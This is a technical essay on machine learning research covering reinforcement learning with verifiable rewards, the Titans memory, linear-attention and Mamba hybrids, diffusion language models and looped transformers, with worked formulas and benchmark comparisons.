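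David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", think the external standard should be the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, programming and science, because new theorems and technologies go beyond what people have written down. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

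Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot has a series of short conversations. It would act through computers, sensors and machines as well as text. It could also develop its own ways of reasoning, with help from a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained to think like people of an earlier century would have inherited their mistaken physics, which only experiments could have corrected.

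Silver and Sutton's biggest departure from current practice is their proposal to use "grounded" rewards, which depend on the results of an action. When an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model learns to write recipes that look good to experts. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, an odd recipe can earn a high reward if the cake is good. For a request such as "improve my fitness", a separate network could combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and exercise into a reward, and adjust the combination if the user is unhappy with the outcome.

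They cite AlphaProof as an early example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that a system can go far beyond its human examples where feedback is fast, exact and easy to get. It is weaker evidence for medicine or business, where a single result may take years to arrive and have many possible causes. RLVR is only a partial version of the proposal, because people supply the problems, the episodes are fairly short and the model's weights are frozen after training.

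### Does RLVR add abilities?

Byrnes attributes the capabilities of language models almost entirely to pretraining, even after the recent work on reinforcement learning. One of his sources, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), started most of the current dispute. It found that models trained with RLVR became much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts.

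The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To reduce the effect of luck, Yue and colleagues sampled n answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

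Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. For example, suppose a test has two problems and the base model (the model before RLVR) solves each one 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives their results for one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

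| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest of these problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Making the trained model's output more random didn't close the gap. Training on solutions written by a stronger model raised performance at every k (the number of attempts per problem) they tested.

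They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, which seems right for the models they tested. Their claim that every successful line of reasoning was already present in the base model is less well supported, because they checked it directly on only two problems, by measuring the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. They also left open whether much more training would change the result.

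The loss at large k may not matter much to somebody who needs one correct answer, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the correct attempt. It matters more for research, where a rare good idea can be worth many failures and training can't reward an idea the model has stopped producing.

### Gains hidden in the average

A model could gain new abilities even as its overall pass@k falls, if it loses more than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked at the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in ordinary RLVR training, the model began to solve some of these, while it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

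They blame the way RLVR allocates its updates. A typical run makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still shifts probability toward the solutions the model already produces most often. On two harder benchmarks, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

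When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Because every sampled answer was wrong, the model learned only what to avoid. This suggests the gain came from making more varied attempts, which is useful but weaker than learning a new method. A more refined version of the technique matched the base model on one of the harder benchmarks and beat it by 0.2 points on the other. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on a 30-problem competition, which amounts to three problems.

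The label "unsolvable" is also somewhat unreliable, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides stronger evidence from tests of an image-reading model on mazes. The base model never solved mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, even in 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. It also solved some with six or seven steps, although it had trained on none longer than five.

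Longer training has produced gains too. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model beat the original on many tests at every number of attempts, and it solved some tasks that the original never did. The gains tended to be largest where the original was weak, and on some mathematics benchmarks the trained model still solved a narrower range of problems than the original. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which RLVR occasionally produced correct solutions outside the base model's practical reach.

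Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides with a theory of how training shifts probability between tokens. The expected change in a token's score is proportional to the probability the model already gives it, so the score of a promising but rare token hardly changes at first, while the scores of familiar good tokens grow quickly. Once those approach their maximum, their growth slows, and occasional successes with the rare token can begin to raise its score. Under this theory, abilities narrow early in training and expand later.

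The theory explains why results might differ, but training length can't be the only reason, since pass@256 kept falling in the longer runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The Nvidia team also used a much wider mix of tasks and took special measures to keep the model exploring. Either of these could have mattered as much as the number of steps.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers another explanation, which makes the disagreement look smaller. It argues that RLVR improves individual steps that a model can already perform, which lets it complete long chains of them. If a model gets each step right half the time, a 20-step solution succeeds about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any realistic pass@k test to detect. At 90% per step, the same solution succeeds about 12% of the time. One can call this a new ability or a more reliable version of old ones.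 *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly says in its survey of earlier work that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

So Byrnes can cite good evidence that RLVR relies heavily on pretraining, but not that pretraining sets a fixed limit on what RLVR can achieve. All of these experiments also used small open models. The leading laboratories spend far more on reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't compare their models before and after that training.

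### Titans: a memory that trains as it reads

RLVR still ends before a model goes into use, but some researchers have designed networks in which part of the weights keep changing afterwards. The best-known example is *Titans* (2024), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, which adds a small neural network to a transformer as a long-term memory. Attention handles the recent text exactly, and the memory stores earlier text in its own weights.

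For each token, the model computes a key kₜ and a value vₜ, as attention does. The memory M should output the value when it receives the key, and its error is

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

where xₜ is the token's vector. The gradient of this error shows how the memory's weights would have to change in order to reduce it. A large gradient means that the token was hard to predict from what the memory already held, and Behrouz and colleagues call this "surprise". The model then updates the memory in two steps:

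Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θₜ sets how strongly the current surprise counts. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over some earlier surprise, so that the memory also records what follows a surprising event. αₜ controls how much the memory forgets, from nothing at 0 to all its previous contents at 1. To recall something, the model sends the memory a query and reads the output, without changing any weights.

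In the simplest case, the memory is one number, currently 1, and its output is that number times the key. If the key is 1 and the value is 3, the squared error is 4 and its gradient is −4. With θ = 0.1 and no earlier surprise, S is 0.4. With α = 0.05, the memory becomes 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35, so its next output for this key will be closer to 3.

The model recomputes η, θ and α as it reads, using functions learned in ordinary next-token training. This lets it keep important material and clear out the rest when the subject changes. Over long texts, retention is sensitive to small changes in α. If α stayed at 0.01, only 37% of a stored item would remain after 100 tokens, and practically none after 1,000. The usual kind of catastrophic forgetting can't occur, because the rest of the network stays frozen and new text can't overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

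Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of Titans with 170 million to 760 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, one version averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.7% for a transformer and 51.5% for a good hybrid model. Titans also did better than competing models at finding facts hidden in very long texts, some of them more than 2 million tokens long. These models are tiny by current standards, so the advantage may not hold in larger ones.

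*Nested Learning* (2025), by Google researchers, extended the idea by treating a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Its test model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks. Those that update rarely should keep old knowledge while those that update often absorb new text. Hope had up to 1.3 billion parameters and did only slightly better than Titans on general language tests.

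Titans makes the distinction between context and weights less clear because its weights change during use, but in the experiments its memory was reset for each text. It also learns to reproduce associations from what it reads, with no reward for discovering that something is false or that a better method exists. It is therefore closer to an improved context window than to the learning that Byrnes or Silver and Sutton have in mind. Its update rule could still be useful in a system capable of that learning if something else selected what to keep permanently.

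### What the models of 2026 have learned and discovered

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning within a task. It puts a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation reports that the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra).

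GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The scores differed because the runs used different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its context. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the lower score to a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one to a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison with other models.

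The 37-point gap supports the view that better memory can make up for frozen weights, at least on tasks of this size. It also means that an impressive score may depend on software that a company built around its model. Neither score is much evidence about the sealed box, because an environment with a few unfamiliar rules doesn't require anything like the layers of concepts in linear algebra. Byrnes similarly discounts the long programming tasks that models now complete, because he thinks a person who had read billions of lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

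Mathematics offers a better test of whether models can go beyond human knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 isn't conclusive, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. But on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

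Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which deserve considerable trust once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine any of them. If even a modest fraction of the results are correct and new, they would refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know. They would not show that a model can learn continually, because one frozen model could produce hundreds of separate results without building on any of them. A later result that relied on a concept the model itself had introduced would be stronger evidence of continual learning.

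Research without a proof checker has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a limit, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the results fit Byrnes's worry about selection. Agents can check automatically whether their code runs, but here experienced researchers had to judge whether the findings were any good.

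## Can another design replace attention?

Titans is one of many designs that summarise earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Most aim to do attention's job with less computation and storage, a more modest goal than continual learning. They now do most of that job well but are still worse than attention at recalling exact details from a long text, so the largest models of this kind keep attention in some layers.

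### From attention to a running total

Linear attention avoids storing every earlier key and value by leaving out the softmax. The output at position t is then

oₜ = Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ)

where the sum runs over all positions i up to t. Only multiplication and addition remain, so one can regroup the terms:

oₜ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The matrix Sₜ doesn't depend on the query. The model can therefore keep this one matrix, update it with each token by the rule

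Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

and discard the token's key and value. The millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, describe a common refinement, which first passes the queries and keys through a function chosen to imitate the exponential in softmax.

This memory can return the wrong value when keys overlap. For example, if each key is two numbers and each value is one number, storing 3 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1) gives S = (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes S to (9, 13). The same query then returns 9, because the new key overlaps with (1, 0). If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can avoid overlapping with one another, so a long text is bound to cause some interference.

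One remedy is to multiply Sₜ₋₁ by a number αₜ between 0 and 1 before adding the new entry, so that old entries fade. But this fades useful and useless entries alike. The delta rule instead corrects the entry for the current key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

The bracket is the difference between what the memory returns for this key and what it should return, and βₜ sets how much of that difference to correct. Suppose a box in a story holds 3 apples and later holds 5, and the memory stores both counts under the key (1, 0). The running total would return 8, while the delta rule with β = 1 would return 5.

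Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interpret this update as a step of gradient descent on the memory's squared error. The Titans memory learns from the same kind of error. Gated DeltaNet, the most widely used version, combines the delta rule with forgetting:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Kimi Linear gives each component of the key its own forgetting rate. In Olmo Hybrid, Dasigi and colleagues double the β in the bracket, which lets the update reverse the sign of a stored component as well as erase it. With a suitable key, this exchanges two entries in the memory, much like swapping two balls, and it lets the model escape the one-pass limit that applies to transformers and most state-space models.

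### How Mamba's update depends on the input

State-space models reached a similar formula by way of control theory. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the core of the earlier Mamba-2 as

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here hₜ is the state, xₜ is the input, yₜ is the output and A is a negative number. The network calculates Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token. In S4, the corresponding values were the same for every token, so the model couldn't store a name while filtering out a filler word.

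Δₜ controls both how much the model forgets and how strongly it records the new token. If A is −1, a Δₜ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new token a weight of 0.01, while a Δₜ of 2 keeps about 14% and gives the new token a weight of 2. B, C and x correspond to attention's key, query and value, so Mamba-2 amounts to linear attention with learned forgetting but without the delta rule.

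Mamba-3 also allows the state to rotate. Rotating it half a turn for each 1 in the input is enough to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Mamba-3 solved this task perfectly in tests, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Another change makes better use of the hardware. When Mamba generates text, it performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, whereas an Nvidia H100 processor can perform about 295, so most of the processor sits idle. One variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic per token in about the same time.

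### Why exact recall suffers

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a model with a fixed-size state cannot. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so it can't distinguish more than 2ᵇ strings. The paper also found that pretrained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying and retrieving text from their context.

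The size of a recurrent layer's memory sets a generous limit on how much text it can hold, though. In Olmo Hybrid, the memory of one such layer holds about 550,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a perfect code could fit some 500,000 tokens in that layer. But *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines retrieval in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using phonebooks of only 150 and 400 entries. Lists that short would fit easily in a memory the size of the Olmo Hybrid layer's.

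A better explanation is that a model with a fixed state has to select what to keep before the question arrives. When a phonebook comes first, the model must summarise every entry as it reads, and similar names interfere with one another. Attention keeps all the entries, so the model can select among them after reading the question.

Newer designs have narrowed the gap in recall but not closed it. Lahoti and colleagues compared models of 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The basic version of Mamba-3 scored 64.5% on a trivia test, close to the transformer's 67.5%. On two tests of extracting facts from documents, it scored 28.5% and 23.4%, far below the transformer's 48.9% and 58.4%.

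Putting attention back in one layer out of six raised Mamba-3's scores on the document tests to 58.5% and 65.9%, both above the transformer's. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests that in a hybrid, the linear layers help build the query and the attention layers use it to look up the stored text. Lahoti and colleagues, who include both creators of the original Mamba, predict that people will use linear layers mostly in hybrids.

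### What a million tokens takes to store

Suppose a transformer has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, every head has a width of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes. For one token, each layer stores 8 × 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values, which takes 4,096 bytes. All 64 layers store about 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a million tokens. A single conversation of that length would need more memory than three 80-gigabyte H100 processors have, even before counting the model's weights.

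If only one layer in four keeps attention, the 16 attention layers store about 66 gigabytes. The other 48 layers each need a fixed-size state. At about 1.1 megabytes per layer, the size Dasigi and colleagues used in Olmo Hybrid, these states add only 53 megabytes, however long the text is. Generation is also faster, because the model reads fewer stored keys and values for each token it writes. A provider can use the freed memory to serve more people at once.

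Sliding-window layers can also save this memory. They use ordinary attention but look back only a fixed distance. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the 48 layers would store 0.8 gigabytes in total, compared with 0.05 for linear layers. That difference hardly matters when the full-attention layers store 66 gigabytes. It matters more at 8,000 tokens, where they store only about 0.5 gigabytes. So for very long texts, the case for linear layers over sliding windows depends mostly on quality.

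### How hybrids compare with transformers

The most useful comparisons train both designs on the same data. Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), an early comparison at a realistic size, trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid, a transformer and a pure Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had the highest average score on 12 common language tasks. Nvidia then used the same approach in its Nemotron-H models. The 8-billion-parameter version in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 24 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers.

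| Comparison | Size and training data | Quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's hybrid and a transformer (2024) | 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | Hybrid 2.65 points higher on average | Up to 8 times as fast at generating text, by prediction |
| Kimi Linear and full attention (2025) | 48 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token, 1.4 trillion tokens | 51.0 and 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test | Up to 6 times the output at a context of 1 million tokens |
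| Pure Mamba-3, best variant, and a transformer (2026) | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 57.6 and 55.4 on average | About 6 times as fast at 16,384 tokens as a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama, and no faster at 512 |
| Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 (2026) | 7 billion parameters, up to 6 trillion tokens | Same score on MMLU, a knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens | About the same speed in early training |

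The Olmo comparison is especially informative because Olmo 3 already uses sliding windows in three quarters of its layers. Dasigi and colleagues replaced those windows with Gated DeltaNet and kept nearly everything else the same, so the gain can't come just from removing full attention. After the middle stage of training, Olmo Hybrid did better than Olmo 3 in every group of tests that its developers used to guide development, though it was slightly worse on two of the four held-out tests. On a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored 76.9 when both models used the same method of extending the context, so more than half of its lead came from using a different method.

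*Kimi Linear* provides the most direct evidence that replacing some full-attention layers with linear ones can improve quality as well as speed. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of linear to full-attention layers in small trial models. A ratio of three to one gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text, at 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention throughout and 5.82 for a ratio of 15 to one. The larger hybrid also learned faster than the full-attention model when both were trained on mathematics with RLVR.

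The type of linear layer also matters. Across a set of tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi Linear averaged 54.5, full attention 52.2, and an otherwise similar hybrid built on Gated DeltaNet 51.2. Kimi Linear scored lower than full attention on two of the tests, so the abstract's claim that it wins on every task is too strong, but the overall results favour it.

Many standard tests are poor at detecting weak memory. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues restricted each layer of ordinary pretrained transformers to the first 4 tokens and the 60 most recent, without any retraining. The models kept 99.0% of their average score on six common tests but lost much more on longer problems. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 75.6% to zero on a set of school mathematics problems, and recovered to 41.7% with a window of 512 tokens. So an architecture could match a transformer on the common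 tests and still have a serious weakness.

The same experiments weaken the evidence that attention weights transfer easily to other designs. Models converted by the method in "The Mamba in the Llama" kept only 86.7% of their original average score, less than the transformers kept when limited to the short window without retraining. Most conversions to linear attention also did worse than a sliding window at finding facts in longer texts. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not test hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, and they acknowledge that training from scratch could give better results.

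### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The strongest evidence against hybrids comes from MiniMax, which built a large one and then switched to full attention. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers and activated about 46 billion parameters per token. Its successor, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by MiniMax's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explains the switch.

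MiniMax's hybrids looked as good as full attention on the tests it was using at the time. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team designed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether results on the substitute would predict performance in a still larger model, or what other weaknesses the tests had missed. Harder tasks also need far more computation before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear, which is a problem for people who want linear attention because they are short of computation.

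Sun also describes several engineering problems. MiniMax ran into serious trouble with numerical precision during reinforcement learning on M1, an earlier reasoning model that used linear attention. Linear attention is more sensitive than full attention to storing numbers in fewer bits. It also makes it harder to reuse stored computation when conversations begin with the same text, which saves providers a lot of work. With full attention, they can reuse the keys and values up to any point in the shared text, but with linear attention, they can reuse the running state only from points where they saved it. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, and Sun thinks developers can solve the problems that prevent this in practice.

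MiniMax also tried adding sliding windows to an existing full-attention model through further training. Quality fell as the context grew longer, which Sun attributes to long-range lookup patterns the model had formed early in pretraining. The failed experiment is evidence against converting a finished model, but weaker evidence about training a hybrid from the start. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* highlights the decision to keep full attention because so many other recent models combine it with other mechanisms.

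*Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) dates MiniMax's explanation to 25 October 2025. Five days later, Zhang and colleagues published Kimi Linear, which they claimed was the first hybrid to beat full attention in a fair comparison. Their design had a better update rule and more attention layers than MiniMax's, and either could explain the different result. Kimi Linear also activates only 3 billion parameters per token, about a fifteenth as many as MiniMax-Text-01. If the weakness in reasoning appears only in larger models, the Kimi comparison could have missed it.

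MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse rather than linear attention. In the design it previewed in May 2026, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company claimed a 9.7-fold speedup in reading a million-token prompt and a 15.6-fold speedup in writing at that length. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* links the design to MiniMax's next model, M3. Sparse attention saves computation but not necessarily storage, because it typically still stores every key and value. Keeping them allows the model to look up an exact detail later.

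### Which models use hybrids now

Several strong open-weight models of 2026 are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February, uses Gated DeltaNet layers alongside attention, as Qwen3-Next did before it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba and attention layers with a mixture of experts, and Nvidia intends it for long tasks that involve planning and tools. Other models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Xiaomi's MiMo, combine full attention with sliding-window attention, which saves much of the same memory without recurrent layers. "Hybrid" can therefore mean quite different things in model comparisons.

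Dasigi and colleagues counted hybrids with up to 9 billion active parameters and up to 36 trillion training tokens, so hybrids are no longer just small experiments. But the builders of the most capable closed models disclose little about their attention layers, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are hybrids. The success of hybrids among open models is weak evidence either way. The leading known alternatives all keep some attention, which is more relevant to the bet between Frankle and Rush.

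### Writing by filling in blanks

Diffusion language models change the order in which a model writes, and most of them keep attention. For example, the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower might have six tokens, all initially masked. The network predicts all six at once. It is most confident about "Paris" and the full stop, so the software keeps those two and leaves the rest masked. In the second round, the network can use "Paris" as context, and the software keeps "The" and "tower". The third round adds "stands" and "in", which completes "The tower stands in Paris." This takes three passes, while an ordinary model would need six.

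Filling several blanks at once can produce combinations that don't fit. Suppose the answer is a two-token city name, and the network assigns equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles". It gives "New" and "Los" half the probability each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" half each for the second. If the software samples the blanks independently, half the answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank at a time avoids the problem but loses the speed advantage. Each round also has to process the whole answer, while an ordinary model processes only the newest token.

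Training uses the same kind of exercise. The software picks a fraction r between 0 and 1 at random, masks each token with probability r, and asks the network to restore the masked ones. The loss is

−(1/r) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible text)

where the sum runs over the masked tokens xᵢ. Dividing by r stops the heavily masked examples from dominating. On average, this loss is an upper bound on the penalty that an ordinary language model minimises, so both methods train a model of the probability of text.

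Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA in 2025 and trained an 8-billion-parameter version from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 of the same size scored 65.4 after training on about 15 trillion tokens. This showed that a large language model doesn't have to write from left to right, but it was not a controlled test of data efficiency, because the two teams used different text. LLaDA's quality also fell when it used fewer rounds, so the early version was little faster in practice.

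Inception, an American company, marketed Mercury Coder on its speed. In 2025, it reported 1,109 tokens per second for the smaller version and 737 for the larger one on H100 processors, up to ten times the speed of other models built to be fast. It claimed similar quality to those models, but not to the most capable models of the time. This speed helps a programmer waiting for a suggestion. A provider serving many people at once gains less, because its processors are already busy and the extra computation in each round takes capacity from other users.

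Later work has brought diffusion models closer to conventional language models. LLaDA 2.0, from late 2025, includes a 100-billion-parameter model that its developers converted from a conventional one. It generates text in blocks from left to right and fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion, so it can store the keys and values of finished blocks. The conversion is another sign that the two kinds of model have much in common.

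The best long-term argument for diffusion may be that it makes better use of scarce text. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 on a fixed collection of text that the models read repeatedly. Ordinary models gained little after about four passes, while diffusion models kept improving for up to about a hundred and eventually did better, because each pass hides different tokens for the model to predict. But the advantage appears only with much more computation, and the experiments used small models. If good text runs out before processors do, this could become a practical reason to switch.

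### Dragon Hatchling

Pathway, an AI company, presents its design as a bridge between transformers and the brain in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025). The model consists of artificial neurons that strengthen their connections when they are active together. The version for graphics processors uses a form of linear attention. In Pathway's tests, models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data.

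That is a reasonable result for a new design, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and many architectures have looked competitive at this size before falling behind at larger ones. A more demanding test would compare Dragon Hatchling with a modern hybrid at 7 billion parameters or more, including on tasks that require exact recall from long texts.

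## Do models that reason in loops or without words do better?

Dragon Hatchling and the hybrids change how a model stores earlier text, while looped transformers keep the usual layers but run them several times for each token. A related group of models reasons in numerical vectors instead of words. Both designs let a model compute more between the words it writes. Loops have clearly improved what a model of a given size can do, but the advantage is small or uncertain when looped and ordinary models train with the same amount of computation.

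### How a loop reuses layers

In an ordinary transformer with 24 layers, every layer has its own weights and each token passes through each layer once. A looped transformer sends the result back through the same layers:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, x)

Here hₜ is the set of vectors (one per token) after t loops, x is the input text, and f is the shared stack of layers. Looping 24 layers four times takes about as much computation as running 96 separate layers, but the model stores the weights of only 24. The extra depth also eases the limit on how long a sequence the model can track in one pass, provided the number of loops grows with the length of the problem.

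*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the first large language model of this kind, which was trained on an American government supercomputer. Two layers convert the text into vectors, a core of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model contains only eight. The core receives the converted text again on every loop, so the input keeps constraining the result as h changes. Other looped models supply the text only at the start. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, so that users could choose a different number later.

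### What passes from one step to the next

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example query "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". Answering it requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer that answers at once has to find the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. If training stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the model has already passed them by the time it identifies Lennon.

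A model with a written chain of thought avoids this by writing "John Lennon". The name becomes part of the input, so the next pass can use it from the first layer.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method developed at Meta. Coconut also starts a new pass, but without choosing a word. It uses the final vector from the last position as the next input, in place of the usual vector for a written token. That vector could mostly represent Lennon while keeping some trace of a singer who recorded a cover version, an alternative that a written name would have discarded.

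A looped transformer passes the vectors at all positions back to its first layer without adding anything to the text. After one loop, one of those vectors may represent Lennon. On the second loop, the layers that supplied the first fact can also supply the second fact.

Looping may also need fewer sequential steps than Coconut. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified network that each loop can join pairs of known connections, which doubles the length of the paths the network has found. A chain of 16 facts could then take about four loops instead of 16 steps. The proof assumes that every position can use information from every other, which isn't true of a normal language model.

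### A controlled test of combining facts

Kohli and colleagues tested the explanation about early and late layers by training small models from scratch on an invented network of 40,000 facts, with 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions left out 5% of the facts. The test questions combined only facts from that 5%.

A transformer with four layers failed completely. Looping the same four layers twice let it solve some of these questions, and more loops made learning faster. The model needed about 2,000 passes through the data to reach its final level with four loops, compared with about 7,000 with two. An ordinary transformer with eight layers, which uses the same amount of computation as four layers looped twice, never got above zero. Kohli and colleagues read its internal vectors and found that it often identified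 the intermediate entity correctly but then failed at the second step, as the explanation predicts.

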